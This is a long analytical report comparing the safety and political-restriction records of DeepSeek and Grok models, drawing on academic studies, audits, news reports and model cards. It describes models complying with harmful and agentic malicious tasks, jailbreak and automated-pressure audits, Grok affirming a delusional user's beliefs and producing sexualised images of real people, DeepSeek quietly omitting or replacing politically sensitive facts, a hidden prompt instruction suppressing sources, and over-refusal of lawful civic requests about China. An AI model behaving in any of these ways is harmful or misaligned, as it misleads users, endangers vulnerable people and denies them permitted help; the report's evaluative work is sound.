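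In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that DeepSeek had done worse than any other model in Anthropic's bioweapons safety test. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and Amodei did not describe the requests, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were made without an attack or how far DeepSeek fell behind the other models. Later biology results for the much newer DeepSeek-V4 from CAISI, which sells no models, give his claim some support.

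### Academic tests of DeepSeek's models

The main fault of case reports is that people publish the answers that shocked them. Controlled studies avoid this. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025), one of the earliest, found that R1 gave ten times as many unsafe answers as OpenAI's o3-mini. R1's unsafe answers were also more severe and often contained excessive detail, while many of o3-mini's doubtful answers were borderline.

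Part of that gap may come from OpenAI's policy check, an extra protection that R1 didn't have. According to the study, which used a test version of o3-mini, this check caught many of the unsafe inputs. The study also varied the writing style of its prompts, and some styles were more likely to get unsafe responses from R1. The result therefore covers more than plainly worded requests.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) likewise found that R1 gave harmful answers to a substantial portion of unsafe prompts. It also compares R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which Cisco's chart did not do, and reports some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe. The two models share a base, so the later training is the most likely cause. DeepSeek's own tests also found R1 less safe. In *DeepSeek-R1*, V3 without the service's filter gave unsafe answers to around 15% of the plain questions, compared with 25.2% for R1.

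This does not prove that learning to reason weakens refusals. DeepSeek's later training of the two models differed in more than one way, and Cisco's results for Grok 4.1 Fast suggest the opposite.

*Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) tested R1 and V3 in Chinese, using categories from the government's *Basic Safety Requirements*, the technical document that preceded the national standard. Its authors believed they were the first to evaluate R1's safety in Chinese. Their test is closer to the duties of DeepSeek's hosted service than one based on any Western list of categories, but they warn that their choice of questions and marking criteria inevitably introduces some bias.

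*Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a much larger Chinese test published in September, examined 9,415 answers from DeepSeek-V3.2 and compared the model with three other Chinese ones. It counted unsafe answers and, separately, violations that were highly actionable, meaning a reader could put them to use.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Highly actionable violations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 11.06% | 4.24% |
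| MiniMax-M2.5 | 12.91% | 5.88% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.63% | 13.66% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 28.43% | 18.55% |

At this sample size, chance accounts for only about one percentage point either way, so the gap between V3.2 and the two safer models is real for these questions. V3.2's unsafe answers also seem to have been more useful to a wrongdoer than Qwen3.5's. If every highly actionable violation also counts as an unsafe answer, such violations make up 58% of V3.2's unsafe answers (13.66/23.63) and 38% of Qwen3.5's.

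V3.2 refused 11.9% of the questions. Qwen3.5 and MiniMax-M2.5 refused much more often, but they also did worse on the study's measure of over-refusal, so part of their safety came with more refusals of harmless requests. The study concludes that refusal rates alone do not explain how the models ranked.

Under the national standard, at least 90% of a model's answers should be free of the listed risks. V3.2 scored 76%, and Qwen3.5, the best of the four models, scored 89%. All four may fall below the standard, but it is more likely that the benchmark's questions are harder than those the assessors use. The result is therefore good evidence that V3.2 lags behind some Chinese rivals, but not that DeepSeek's service would fail an official assessment.

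### Grok in controlled tests

Researchers have tested DeepSeek's models on plain harmful requests far more thoroughly than Grok models. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), by a team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, covers both developers, but its safety results are for Grok 3 mini, not the full Grok 3. The team wrote 120 new harmful prompts, which could not have been in the models' training data, and scored jailbreaks separately.

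The team concluded that reasoning models with open weights may be more vulnerable to harmful prompts and jailbreaks than closed ones. Its caution is justified, because testing only 120 prompts leaves a margin of error of up to nine percentage points either way. The team also used both the official service and other providers to reach DeepSeek's models, so the same safeguards may not have applied in every test. Because the team is Chinese, its finding is hard to dismiss as American hostility to DeepSeek.

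Holistic AI's audit is still the closest thing to a controlled result for the full Grok 4. In that audit, done in July 2025 before xAI finished its framework, the model gave unsafe answers to 15% of overtly malicious requests.

Microsoft also tested Grok 4 before offering it to business customers. On the model's catalogue page, last updated in September 2025, Microsoft calls it "less aligned" than the other models it had evaluated and sold directly through its Azure cloud service. It mentions a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. It advises customers to add a safety system prompt and Microsoft's content filter, and to run their own tests.

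Microsoft earns money when customers use Grok 4, so its warning is more credible than a rival's would be, although Microsoft also sells the filter it recommends. The warning gives no rates and groups harmful content with jailbreaks, so it doesn't show how often Grok 4 answered harmful requests made without a jailbreak. It also compares Grok 4 with other products rather than with xAI's rules, and a model could be less cautious than every rival in the catalogue and still refuse everything its developer's policy covers.

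### Replies to a delusional user

Some harmful conversations contain no request for anything forbidden. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, April 2026), by researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London, reports how five models respond to a user who is losing touch with reality.

One researcher played "Lee", a fictional man with depression who comes to believe that the world is a computer simulation. Lee talked to ChatGPT, running GPT-5 Instant, for 116 turns. The team then gave the transcript to each of the five models as if it were the model's own earlier conversation, and added a new message from Lee. None of the five held the long conversation itself, although 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* gives the impression that each did.

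The team sent each model 12 of the new messages three times: with no transcript, with the first 50 turns and with all 116. It sent four more only with the full transcript, because they made no sense without it. This gave 40 answers per model, of which the team scored 39. Human raters marked each of these from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour, such as accepting the delusion as true, and for protective behaviour, such as directing Lee to outside help. The raters did not know which model had written each answer.

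| Model | Average risk score | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

Chance could explain the differences among the first three models, but it is not a plausible explanation for the gap between them and the other two. Grok stood out mainly because its risk score was already 1.65 with no transcript, compared with 0.77 for GPT-4o, which got worse as the conversation grew longer. Grok's failures therefore had little to do with the borrowed transcript, whose use would otherwise be the main objection to the method.

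In these opening exchanges, Grok agreed with Lee that a hostile double was haunting his mirror and recommended a ritual against it. It also gave him steps for cutting off his family, and when he claimed special powers over the simulation, it advised him on recruiting followers. After the full transcript, one message used a metaphor to hint at suicide, and Grok responded approvingly. The team generated five more answers to that message, of which four were approving and one hedged.

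Nicholls and colleagues suggest that Grok tends to treat a strange message as an invitation to write fiction together. Grok could respond sensibly when a message contained fewer story elements. For example, it discouraged Lee from stopping his psychiatric medication without supervision. When he said he loved it, Grok replied that it had to be "maximally truthful" and had no feelings. After the team added more plot to the message, Grok said it loved him too.

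No refusal rule covered these conversations. The framework in force on 16 December 2025, when the team ran the test, dealt with criminal intent and severe harm to others, and Lee intended no crime. A refusal would hardly have been the right answer. The two safer models kept talking to Lee, questioned his beliefs and urged him to contact other people. Grok's answers conflict more with what xAI says about truth, since confirming a haunting gives the user false information.

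The team generated only one answer to most of the messages. It also used a programming interface without a system prompt, so the Grok app might do better. Nicholls told 404 Media that the safer models show better behaviour is technically feasible. *DelusionEval* (2026) used 589 real conversation histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. It tested Grok 4 among other models and found substantial rates of delusion-linked behaviour in every model family.

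DeepSeek-V3 did badly in a similar test. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day as a user gradually became psychotic. They did not test Grok. Four trained raters judged when each model began to treat the messages as signs of illness. DeepSeek-V3 never did, and neither did Claude Sonnet 4 or two versions of Gemini 2.5. DeepSeek-V3 mentioned professional help only once, on day 3.

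The test used only one conversation per model, so the exact ranking may be partly luck. DeepSeek has published nothing on how its models should answer a user in this state. China's Interim Measures require services offered to the public to respect users' mental well-being, but the national standard does not require providers to prepare refusal questions for risks to it.

### Common Sense Media's audit of Grok

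A product audit examines what an ordinary user gets, with all the developer's filters and instructions in place. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that rates media for families, tested Grok between November 2025 and 22 January 2026 for its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). The testers used accounts for users aged 13 to 17 on the phone app, the website and Grok's account on X. They avoided jailbreaks too sophisticated for most teenagers, so many of the requests were plain or nearly so.

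The organisation rated Grok's risk "unacceptable". A tester with a 14-year-old's account got specific guidance on violence and illegal drugs from Grok on X. Grok gave information about self-harm methods and responded appropriately only to the most explicit statements about self-harm. It also gave practical encouragement for disordered eating. A companion character meant for teenagers drifted into sexual content during long conversations, even with Kids Mode on. Grok's answers were generally less restrained on X than in the app.

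The audit gives examples but does not report how many prompts its testers tried, so no compliance rate can be calculated. The testers also did not try the same prompts on rival chatbots. The audit can show that these failures occurred in the finished product, where a missing system prompt cannot explain them, but not how common they were.

Few of the findings fall under a refusal rule. A teenager who asks about drugs shows no clear intent to cause others severe harm, and disordered eating is not a crime. xAI's terms of service set a minimum age of 13 and require a parent's permission for users aged 13 to 17. They also warn that users may encounter sexual situations, coarse language or violence. The terms make families responsible, and the website did not ask for a user's age. Common Sense Media rightly sees this as a gap between policy and practice, but the policy is an age limit, not a promise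 that Grok will refuse.

The audit also quotes xAI's description of Grok as willing to answer "almost any question". Much of what the testers found, such as jokes about obese people and support for conspiracy theories, fits that description, though supporting conspiracy theories conflicts with the company's promise to seek the truth.

### The sexualised-image episode

In the best-known failure on plain requests, X users replied to photographs of real people and asked Grok to undress the subjects or put them in revealing clothes. Grok then posted the edited pictures publicly. Most of the victims were women and girls, and some of the images showed minors. Common Sense Media traces the practice to the summer of 2025 and reports that it became a trend in December.

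Users stated what they wanted in a few ordinary words. xAI and X blamed the users and "adversarial hacking". Hacking does not explain these short public requests, though it may explain some later ones.

The audit cites a Bloomberg figure of nearly 6,700 an hour in early January, but describes it as requests in one place and images in another. If the figure counts images, Grok complied nearly 6,700 times an hour, but if it counts requests, some of them may have failed. Calculating a compliance rate would require both the number of requests and the number of images.

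xAI's rules covered some of these requests more clearly than others. The Grok 4 model card lists child sexual exploitation among the things that the model should refuse to help with, so sexualised images of minors broke the company's stated policy, provided that the policy extended to the image tool. Images of adults are harder to place. Undressing someone without consent is a crime in some countries but not in all, and xAI's framework also required a risk of severe harm. The user policy in force told customers to obey the law and not to harm people, but it lacked the explicit ban on digital undressing that appeared in the version of August 2026.

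xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) also says that the company monitors people's interactions with Grok on X, "observing and rapidly responding" to risks of the kind the document covers. xAI kept this passage in the version it issued at the end of December, when the trend was already under way. The document deals mainly with mass-casualty weapons and loss of control, so xAI's slow response to the images did not strictly break the promise. But it casts doubt on how well the monitoring works, because anyone on X could see the requests.

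xAI introduced its restrictions in steps. By 9 January 2026 it had moved image generation behind a paid subscription, which limited who could make such pictures without forbidding them. On 15 January it restricted the editing of images of real people on X in places where the results are illegal. By then California's attorney general had opened an investigation, and other governments had begun their own or blocked the service.

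Common Sense Media retested Grok and found that it was still relatively easy to make revealing images of real people with a free account. Users also got around the new limits by using less explicit wording or hiding their location. The organisation dates this retest to 15 January, the day of the second restriction, so that restriction may not yet have reached every user. It says repeated tests gave the same result after xAI added safeguards, but it does not report how many attempts failed.

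## Political restrictions in DeepSeek and Grok

DeepSeek's models also restrict answers about Chinese politics, as Chinese law requires of chatbots offered to the public. If they restricted these answers much more reliably than they refused harmful requests, the company's priorities would be a likely explanation for the difference.

### Audits of DeepSeek's political answers

The main peer-reviewed audit is Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). They asked nine models, four of them Chinese, 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions drew on Human Rights Watch reports, events the Chinese government had censored on social media, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages it had blocked. Pan and Xu wrote the questions in June 2023, long before R1 appeared, so they did not choose them to target DeepSeek. They usually ran 100 separate conversations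 per model, and they tested almost every model in both Chinese and English.

When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4o never refused. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, meaning they lacked the key facts. This was the highest rate of any model, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. Some inaccurate answers disputed the question, some avoided the point, and some were invented. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist.

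Refusals apparently did not count as inaccurate, because another Chinese model, BaiChuan, refused 60% of questions but had an inaccuracy rate of only 8%. DeepSeek therefore failed to give the key facts in 50% to 58% of its replies, depending on whether its 22% inaccuracy rate covers all replies or only those that weren't refusals.

The gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so general weakness cannot explain most of it. The language of the question cannot explain most of it either, because it made less difference than the model's origin. Pan and Xu warn that their study does not prove that regulation caused the refusals. They also tested the models through programming interfaces, so app users might get different responses.

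Counting refusals misses answers that quietly change the subject. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, looked for these by comparing R1's written reasoning with its final answer. They took 646 topics from an archive of censored articles kept by China Digital Times, a media organisation that tracks Chinese censorship, and asked R1 in Chinese to comment on each. Only 12 topics (1.9%) produced an error or a blank reply. For another 72 (11.1%), R1 mentioned the topic in its reasoning but used none of the topic's keywords in its answer. Neither happened with a small comparison set of 20 topics unrelated to China.

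Qiu and colleagues also found that R1's answers favoured words common in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. This is weak evidence of propaganda, because the words include "innovation", "enhance" and "influence".

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) give much stronger evidence of official phrasing in *R1dacted*. They first removed any prompt that one of three other models flagged as unsafe, to exclude requests that most developers would want a model to refuse. They then collected about 10,030 English prompts, mostly from Reddit and Twitter, that R1 would not answer properly. R1 gave a stock reply favourable to China in 97.3% of these cases and openly refused in only 2.7%, so an audit that searched for apologies would have missed nearly all of them.

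The 10,030 prompts include only those R1 failed on, so they cannot show how often R1 restricts political answers. To measure that, Naseh and colleagues generated 30 new questions for each of 96 sensitive categories. R1 restricted every answer in 66 categories and more than 90% of answers in another 20. The lowest rate they highlight is 67%, for the Great Leap Forward. If no category was lower, R1 restricted at least 95% of answers overall.

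They also translated the original prompts. R1 restricted 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi.

These rates are far higher than those of Qiu and colleagues, who suggest that Naseh and colleagues tested smaller models with stricter moderation. In fact, Naseh and colleagues tested the full R1 and found almost no restriction in the smaller models. The two teams' definitions differ, and Qiu and colleagues would not count a stock reply about Taiwan as an omission if it used the word "Taiwan". But R1 also wrote out its reasoning on nearly all of Qiu and colleagues' topics, whereas it skipped this step in the cases that Naseh and colleagues counted, so the questions or the version of R1 behind DeepSeek's interface may have been different.

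Official phrasing can also enter a model by accident. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* of how Chinese propaganda gets into CulturaX, an open training dataset, and suggests that the effects may reach American models too. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, a peer-reviewed 2025 study, reports signs of censorship bias in every model it covers. R1's stock replies are unlikely to be accidental, however, because they are so uniform and R1 skips its usual reasoning before giving them. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeat Party narratives more often than American models do, which could be accidental or deliberate.

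### How researchers separate training from filtering

Researchers can test whether a political restriction is in the model's weights or in the service's filter by putting the same question to DeepSeek's service and to a downloaded copy of the model. In the service, an error message without any reasoning suggests that a filter blocked the request. If an answer starts to appear and then vanishes, a filter has probably checked the output and withdrawn it.

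Naseh and colleagues print a question about the historical background to Taiwan's independence movement. In response, R1 gave no reasoning and said that Taiwan had always been part of China. If a tester gets this reply from a downloaded copy with no system prompt, it must come from training, because there is no filter.

She then asks the app the same question. If it gives the same reply, training is enough to explain the reply, although the app may also have a filter that was not triggered. If it gives an error message, the service has added its own block.

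If the downloaded copy gives a factual history, but the app begins a similar one and then replaces it with an apology, the restriction is in the service, and people who run the weights themselves will not encounter it. Because a model's answers vary, the tester should repeat the question several times by each route, using the same version of the model for both.

The evidence suggests that R1's restrictions come mainly from training. Naseh and colleagues report that they persist when people run the model privately. They also tested DeepSeek-V3 through Microsoft's Azure cloud, outside DeepSeek's own service, and it still restricted 13.4% of the prompts. In the audit by Qiu and colleagues, DeepSeek's interface returned an explicit risk warning for only four of the 646 topics. The eight blank replies could have had other causes. The team did not put the same questions to a downloaded copy, so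 the 72 omissions could come from training or from a later step in the service.

When R1 skips its reasoning, that is a useful sign of a trained restriction. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found that R1 had skipped its reasoning in 96% of the refusals examined. Skipping the reasoning does not seem to cause the refusals, since R1 refused only three of 100 harmless questions when the researchers forced it to skip its reasoning.

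A restriction in a model's weights does not necessarily carry over to models derived from it. DeepSeek trained six smaller models on R1's output, and in the tests by Naseh and colleagues, none of the six restricted more than 0.3% of the prompts. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), however, states that such models inherit the political restrictions.

### Political and harmful requests compared

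If a DeepSeek model refused many political questions but few harmful requests, that would show that DeepSeek can make its models refuse, through training or filtering, but does so unevenly. The comparison is valid only if the tester measures both refusal rates on the same version, through the same access route, and with a jailbreak for both or for neither. CAISI's 2025 evaluation does not support this comparison because it used a jailbreak for the malicious requests but not for the political questions, where it counted repeated narratives instead of refusals.

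The closest study is *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, a September preprint by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026). They sent both kinds of request to ten models, including one from DeepSeek, with the same settings and no attack. The table gives DeepSeek's results in English.

| Type of request | Number | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, not political | 58 | 100% |
| Harmful and political, such as rigging an election | 58 | 79% |
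| Lawful civic request about China | 72 | 90% |
| The same civic request about another country | 72 | 11% |

The civic requests were for peaceful activities. Half were for help organising people, for example for a petition or a strike, and half were for help writing about the user's own opinion. Some supported the government and others opposed it. The versions about China and about other countries differed only in the names of the cities and the government. DeepSeek refused 65 of the 72 requests about China and 8 of the 72 about other countries, so in at least 57 cases it refused the version about China and helped with the one about another country.

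These results show a strong political restriction in DeepSeek. Its clearest fault was over-refusal on China. It refused lawful requests about China more often than requests for help with political abuses, although chance could explain that difference. It also refused every plain harmful request that was not political.

The perfect score on non-political harm probably overstates the model's safety. The requests came from AdvBench, a public list from 2023 that developers have had plenty of time to train on, and the other three large Chinese models also scored 100%. The sample was also small: a model that answers 6% of such requests could still refuse all 58. On the harder Chinese questions in *Who Judges the Judges?*, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave unsafe answers about 24% of the time.

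Liu and colleagues identify the model only as "DeepSeek", so it is unclear which version they tested. They counted blocks by a provider's platform as refusals and acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of the service from those of the model's weights. Language models graded the answers, and people who checked a sample of 480 closely agreed with the grades.

DeepSeek's refusals also differed from the usual pattern of Chinese censorship. Research on social media has found that censors tolerate much criticism of the government but suppress posts that could bring people together to act. Two of the other Chinese models, Doubao and Qwen3.8 Max, refused requests to organise people over 40 percentage points more often than requests to write an opinion. DeepSeek refused requests to organise people two points less often than requests to write an opinion, even though it could tell the two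 kinds apart almost perfectly when the team asked it to classify them. Its refusals depended instead on whether the request concerned China.

The results also depend on the language of the test. Across the four large Chinese models, the gap in refusals between requests about China and requests about other countries was 62 points in English but 18 in Chinese. This is partly because the models often gave hedged or partial help in Chinese, which did not count as refusal. When the team counted these answers as unhelpful, the gap in Chinese rose to 32 points.

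American models showed a milder form of the same bias. They refused 23% of the civic requests about China and none of those about other countries, so Chinese regulation cannot be the only reason a model treats China differently.

Liu and colleagues attacked the models only with political requests, so their study cannot show whether political refusals withstand attack better than other refusals do. Their automated search for alternative wordings got DeepSeek to answer 87.5% of the harmful political requests it had refused in English, 58% in Chinese and 27% in French. The weakness of the English refusals is some evidence against the idea that DeepSeek can build strong refusals and reserves them for politics, but the requests concerned authoritarian abuses in general, not criticism of Beijing.

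### What changed between V3 and R1

The best evidence of uneven treatment comes from two sources on the older models, which together show that R1 was stricter than V3 about politics but less strict about harm. Naseh and colleagues selected prompts for which R1 restricted its answers, and V3 restricted 13.4% of its answers to the same prompts. R1's restriction rate was also very high on the unselected questions, so the selection cannot explain most of the difference. In DeepSeek's own unfiltered tests, R1 gave more unsafe answers than V3 to plain harmful questions.

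This is consistent with DeepSeek putting more effort into political training than into training R1 to refuse harmful requests. However, the studies being compared used different questions and judges, and DeepSeek has not published what political examples it used, if any. R1's reasoning training may have weakened its refusals of harmful requests as a side effect, while a separate set of political examples may have strengthened its refusals of political questions.

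Political restrictions may also be easier to train than refusals of harmful requests such as fraud. Naseh and colleagues added just 30 restricted answers about Taiwan to the training data of a small Qwen model, which then gave restricted answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its mathematics and science scores hardly fell, though it also began to restrict its answers on other political subjects. A model can learn to give a stock reply whenever Taiwan comes up, but to refuse to help with fraud, it has to recognise a harmful purpose in requests that may share no vocabulary, while still answering honest questions about fraud. DeepSeek's success with political restrictions does not prove that the same effort would have worked equally well for fraud.

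### The February 2025 instruction to Grok

Grok's best-documented political restriction was an instruction in its system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Users found it within a week of Grok 3's launch. Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the instruction. Babuschkin said that an employee had added it without asking anyone, that xAI had removed it as soon as users pointed it out, and that Musk was not involved.

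Babuschkin blamed the change on a former OpenAI employee who, he said, had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. According to eWeek, he said that the employee had seen negative posts on X and wanted to help, and that xAI's code reviewers had missed the change. The Decoder (2025) quotes him as calling it "obviously not in line with our values". VentureBeat reports that Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, publicly asked whether people could change Grok's prompt without review. If Babuschkin's account is right, xAI did review the change but failed to catch it. xAI is the only source for his account of who was responsible.

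The instruction removed evidence from the searches behind Grok's answers but did not make Grok refuse anything, so a user could have received a confident reply with no sign that anything was missing. This resembled R1's omissions more than its refusals. Whoever wrote the instruction, it conflicted directly with Musk's promise of a "maximally truth-seeking" model.

The Grok instruction also differs greatly from DeepSeek's restrictions. It covered one narrow subject, and xAI could remove it by deleting a sentence. Users found it because they could read the prompt. R1's restrictions are in its weights, where nobody can read them, so researchers needed thousands of questions to map them. One brief instruction is weak evidence of a lasting policy at xAI, but it shows that the company's published aims did not prevent political interference with its product.

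The text of xAI's system prompt and xAI's admission make the source of this restriction in Grok clear. If the source were unclear, a tester could compare Grok's answers with and without the system prompt to separate the effects of training from those of added instructions.

### Whether Grok is more open on contentious subjects

Nolan writes that Grok had fewer guardrails than some of its competitors and mentions its "Unhinged Mode", which xAI designed to give offensive answers. However, a model that gives offensive answers can still avoid political questions.

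Grok's answers that criticize or contradict Musk are better examples of openness. When Fortune asked about Musk using prompts that other users had tried, Grok replied that he amplifies disinformation. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that Grok has often contradicted Musk's opinions on immigration and transgender issues. These cases show that Grok does not simply repeat its owner's opinions, but they do not show how often it declines to discuss a subject.

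xAI has also restricted some political answers openly. In February 2025 Grok told users that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty. Babuschkin called this a "really terrible and bad failure", and xAI patched it. Few people would object to that decision, but it means that even xAI does not want Grok to say everything that a user can get out of it.

Independent researchers have measured Grok's political refusals much less than DeepSeek's. Neither Pan and Xu nor Liu and colleagues tested Grok, and the anecdotes give no refusal rate. Grok's poor results on harmful requests don't show how often it refuses political ones, because a model that helps with fraud may still evade questions about elections.

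GPT-4o answered all of Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese, and the four American models tested by Liu and colleagues refused none of the civic requests about countries other than China. Grok could at best equal its American rivals on ordinary political questions like these. It could be more open than they were on the civic requests about China, of which the American models refused 23%.

Some rivals are also cautious about writing political content. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of 19 models, compares requests based on 50 factual claims critical of China with requests based on other political claims, to separate censorship from general caution. Claude Opus 5 complied with 83% of the China requests but only 70% of the others, so a less restricted model could plausibly do better on the latter. Ten of the 19 models treated the two groups much alike, so being open about China would not by itself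 set Grok apart.

A low refusal rate on the political abuses that Liu and colleagues tested would not support xAI's claim either. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash refused only 21% of those requests, compared with 90% for GPT-5.5, but complying with a request to help rig an election is not the truth-seeking that xAI describes. The claim that Grok is less restricted on contentious speech is plausible but unproven. A fair test would send the same lawful requests, including requests to criticize Musk, to Grok and its rivals, and would use the finished product with its system prompt.

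## The developers' own test results beside outside results

xAI has published refusal results for most versions of Grok since August 2025, and its figures for chat are nearly all close to zero. Outside testers have usually found higher ones. DeepSeek has published one detailed evaluation, of R1, with much worse results for its own model.

### xAI's results from Grok 4 to Grok 4.6

The table gives the share of harmful requests or tasks that each model carried out in xAI's own tests, so lower is better. The figures for the coding model come from xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) and those for Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*.

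| Model | Harmful chat requests | With jailbreaks | Harmful agent tasks (AgentHarm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 0% | 0% to 1% | 14% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Grok 4.1, reasoning on | 7% | 2% | 14% |
| Grok 4.1, reasoning off | 5% | 0% | 4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0% | 0% to 2% | 30% |
| Grok 4.5 | 1.10% | 0.73% | No figure |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.93% | 0.04% | No figure |

AgentHarm is a public benchmark that tests whether a model with tools will follow instructions to carry out openly malicious tasks, such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment. The figures here are for tasks without a jailbreak.

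### Why Grok 4.20 scores 0%, 14% and 30%

According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the model answered almost no harmful requests in chat but carried out 30% of the AgentHarm tasks. xAI says that Grok 4.20 "refuses most requests" on AgentHarm and that the company will explore further measures, such as real-time monitoring. xAI had used the same words about Grok 4.1, which carried out less than half that percentage of the tasks.

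xAI does not explain the gap between chat and agent tasks. One likely reason is that xAI wrote the chat requests to match its own policy and trained the model on similar material, whereas other researchers wrote AgentHarm. An agent task also arrives as a job with several steps, and a model may attend to the next step and lose sight of the purpose.

The 30% AgentHarm result is the most damaging figure xAI has published about adherence. The tasks are explicitly malicious and include no attack on the model's safeguards, and xAI says in the same card that it trains Grok 4.20 to refuse requests that show a clear intent to break the law. Some of the harassment tasks may be legal in some places, but fraud and cybercrime are not. SpaceXAI gives no AgentHarm figure for Grok 4.5 or 4.6, so its later cards do not show whether the rate has fallen.

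xAI also ran an automated audit. An auditing program started from scenarios that people had written, developed each into a detailed situation and put pressure on the model to misbehave. The results below are the share of scenarios in which each model cooperated with misuse.

| Audit condition | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 19% | 33% | 14% |
| Agent tasks | 16% | 24% | 18% |
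| With xAI's system prompt overridden | 16% | 20% | 32% |

Grok 4 scored 0% on the fixed list of chat requests but cooperated in about a fifth of the audit's chat scenarios. The fixed list makes each request only once, while the auditing program builds a context that makes the request seem more acceptable, which is closer to what a determined user would do. Grok 4.20's 14% in the audit is therefore compatible with its 0% on the fixed list, and the 14% is an improvement on both earlier models.

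Grok 4.20 did worse than its predecessors in the last row. xAI calls this a side effect of training the model to follow system prompts better, since some system prompts encourage misuse. Developers using the API can write system prompts, but users of the Grok app normally cannot.

The audit also measured how often the models validated a user's persistent delusions. The rates were 4% for Grok 4, 8% for Grok 4.1 and 2% for Grok 4.20. Nicholls and colleagues reported much worse results for Grok 4.1 Fast. They used a different method, so the two results do not contradict each other, but a reader who had seen only xAI's 8% would not have expected their findings.

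### Figures that cannot be compared

Grok 4.1's result was 7% and Grok 4's was 0%, but the two tests covered different languages. In the Grok 4.1 card, xAI admits that an error had limited its earlier tests to English prompts, although the full set has six languages. If each language had an equal share and Grok 4.1 answered no English requests, it answered about 8.4% of the requests in the other five (7 × 6/5). Grok 4 may have been just as weak in those languages. xAI had described the translations as part of Grok 4's test, so readers could not have noticed the error.

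In the jailbreak column, xAI's figure for Grok 4.1 counts only cases where a jailbreak made the model answer a request it would otherwise have refused. This is why, with reasoning on, the model's rate of answering harmful requests looks lower under attack (2%) than without one (7%). Out of 1,000 harmful requests, Grok 4.1 would answer 70 without a jailbreak. If jailbreaks then unlocked 2% of the other 930, that would add about 19, for a total of 89, or roughly 9%. For Grok 4, xAI added jailbreaks to the whole set and counted every answer, so the two models' jailbreak figures are not comparable.

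xAI rounds Grok 4.20's chat result to "0.00", which covers any rate below 0.5%. The model could have answered 14 prompts out of 3,000 and still scored "0.00". Grok 4.6's rate of 0.93% could therefore be less than half a percentage point higher than Grok 4.20's.

xAI's original test used only requests with clear criminal intent. For Grok 4.5 and 4.6, SpaceXAI switched to requests whose intent ranges from overt to well hidden, which are harder to refuse. A rate of 0.93% on the new set may well be a better performance than 0% on the old one. But the new set measures adherence less directly, because a rule about clear intent hardly covers a request whose intent is well hidden. Only the results for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 can be safely compared, and they show a small improvement, from 1.10% to 0.93%.

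### Grok 4.6 under attack

SpaceXAI's standard jailbreaks worked on Grok 4.5 in 0.73% of cases and on Grok 4.6 in 0.04%. But on StrongREJECT, a public set of tests, compliance rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. SpaceXAI does not explain the increase.

Chance might explain the rise, depending on how many attacks the test used, which SpaceXAI does not give. With 300 attacks, the rise would be from about 5 answers to 12, and two equally safe models could easily differ by that much. With 3,000 attacks, it would be from 45 to 117, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

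If the rise is real, it is probably because SpaceXAI collects the standard jailbreaks itself and patches each failure. A model should improve fastest on attacks its developer already knows. StrongREJECT comes from outside the company, so it may be a better guide to how Grok 4.6 handles attacks SpaceXAI has not collected. SpaceXAI also reports 1.0% for longer attacks, including conversations of several turns, but has no earlier figure to compare it with.

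*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) ranks Grok 4.5 as the most vulnerable of four leading models, although SpaceXAI's model card reports an average compliance rate of 0.73%. FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a single attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The average compliance rate can stay low even when such an attack exists.

SpaceXAI's hacking test gives a very different ranking from FAR.AI's. With the usual safeguards on, Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of the harmful and dual-use requests, compared with 22.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 25.0% for GPT-5.5 and 35.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol was one of two models that withstood every attack FAR.AI tried. SpaceXAI decided which requests a model should refuse, and OpenAI may want its models to answer some of the dual-use ones, so the 35.7% does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol is easy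 to attack or breaks OpenAI's rules.

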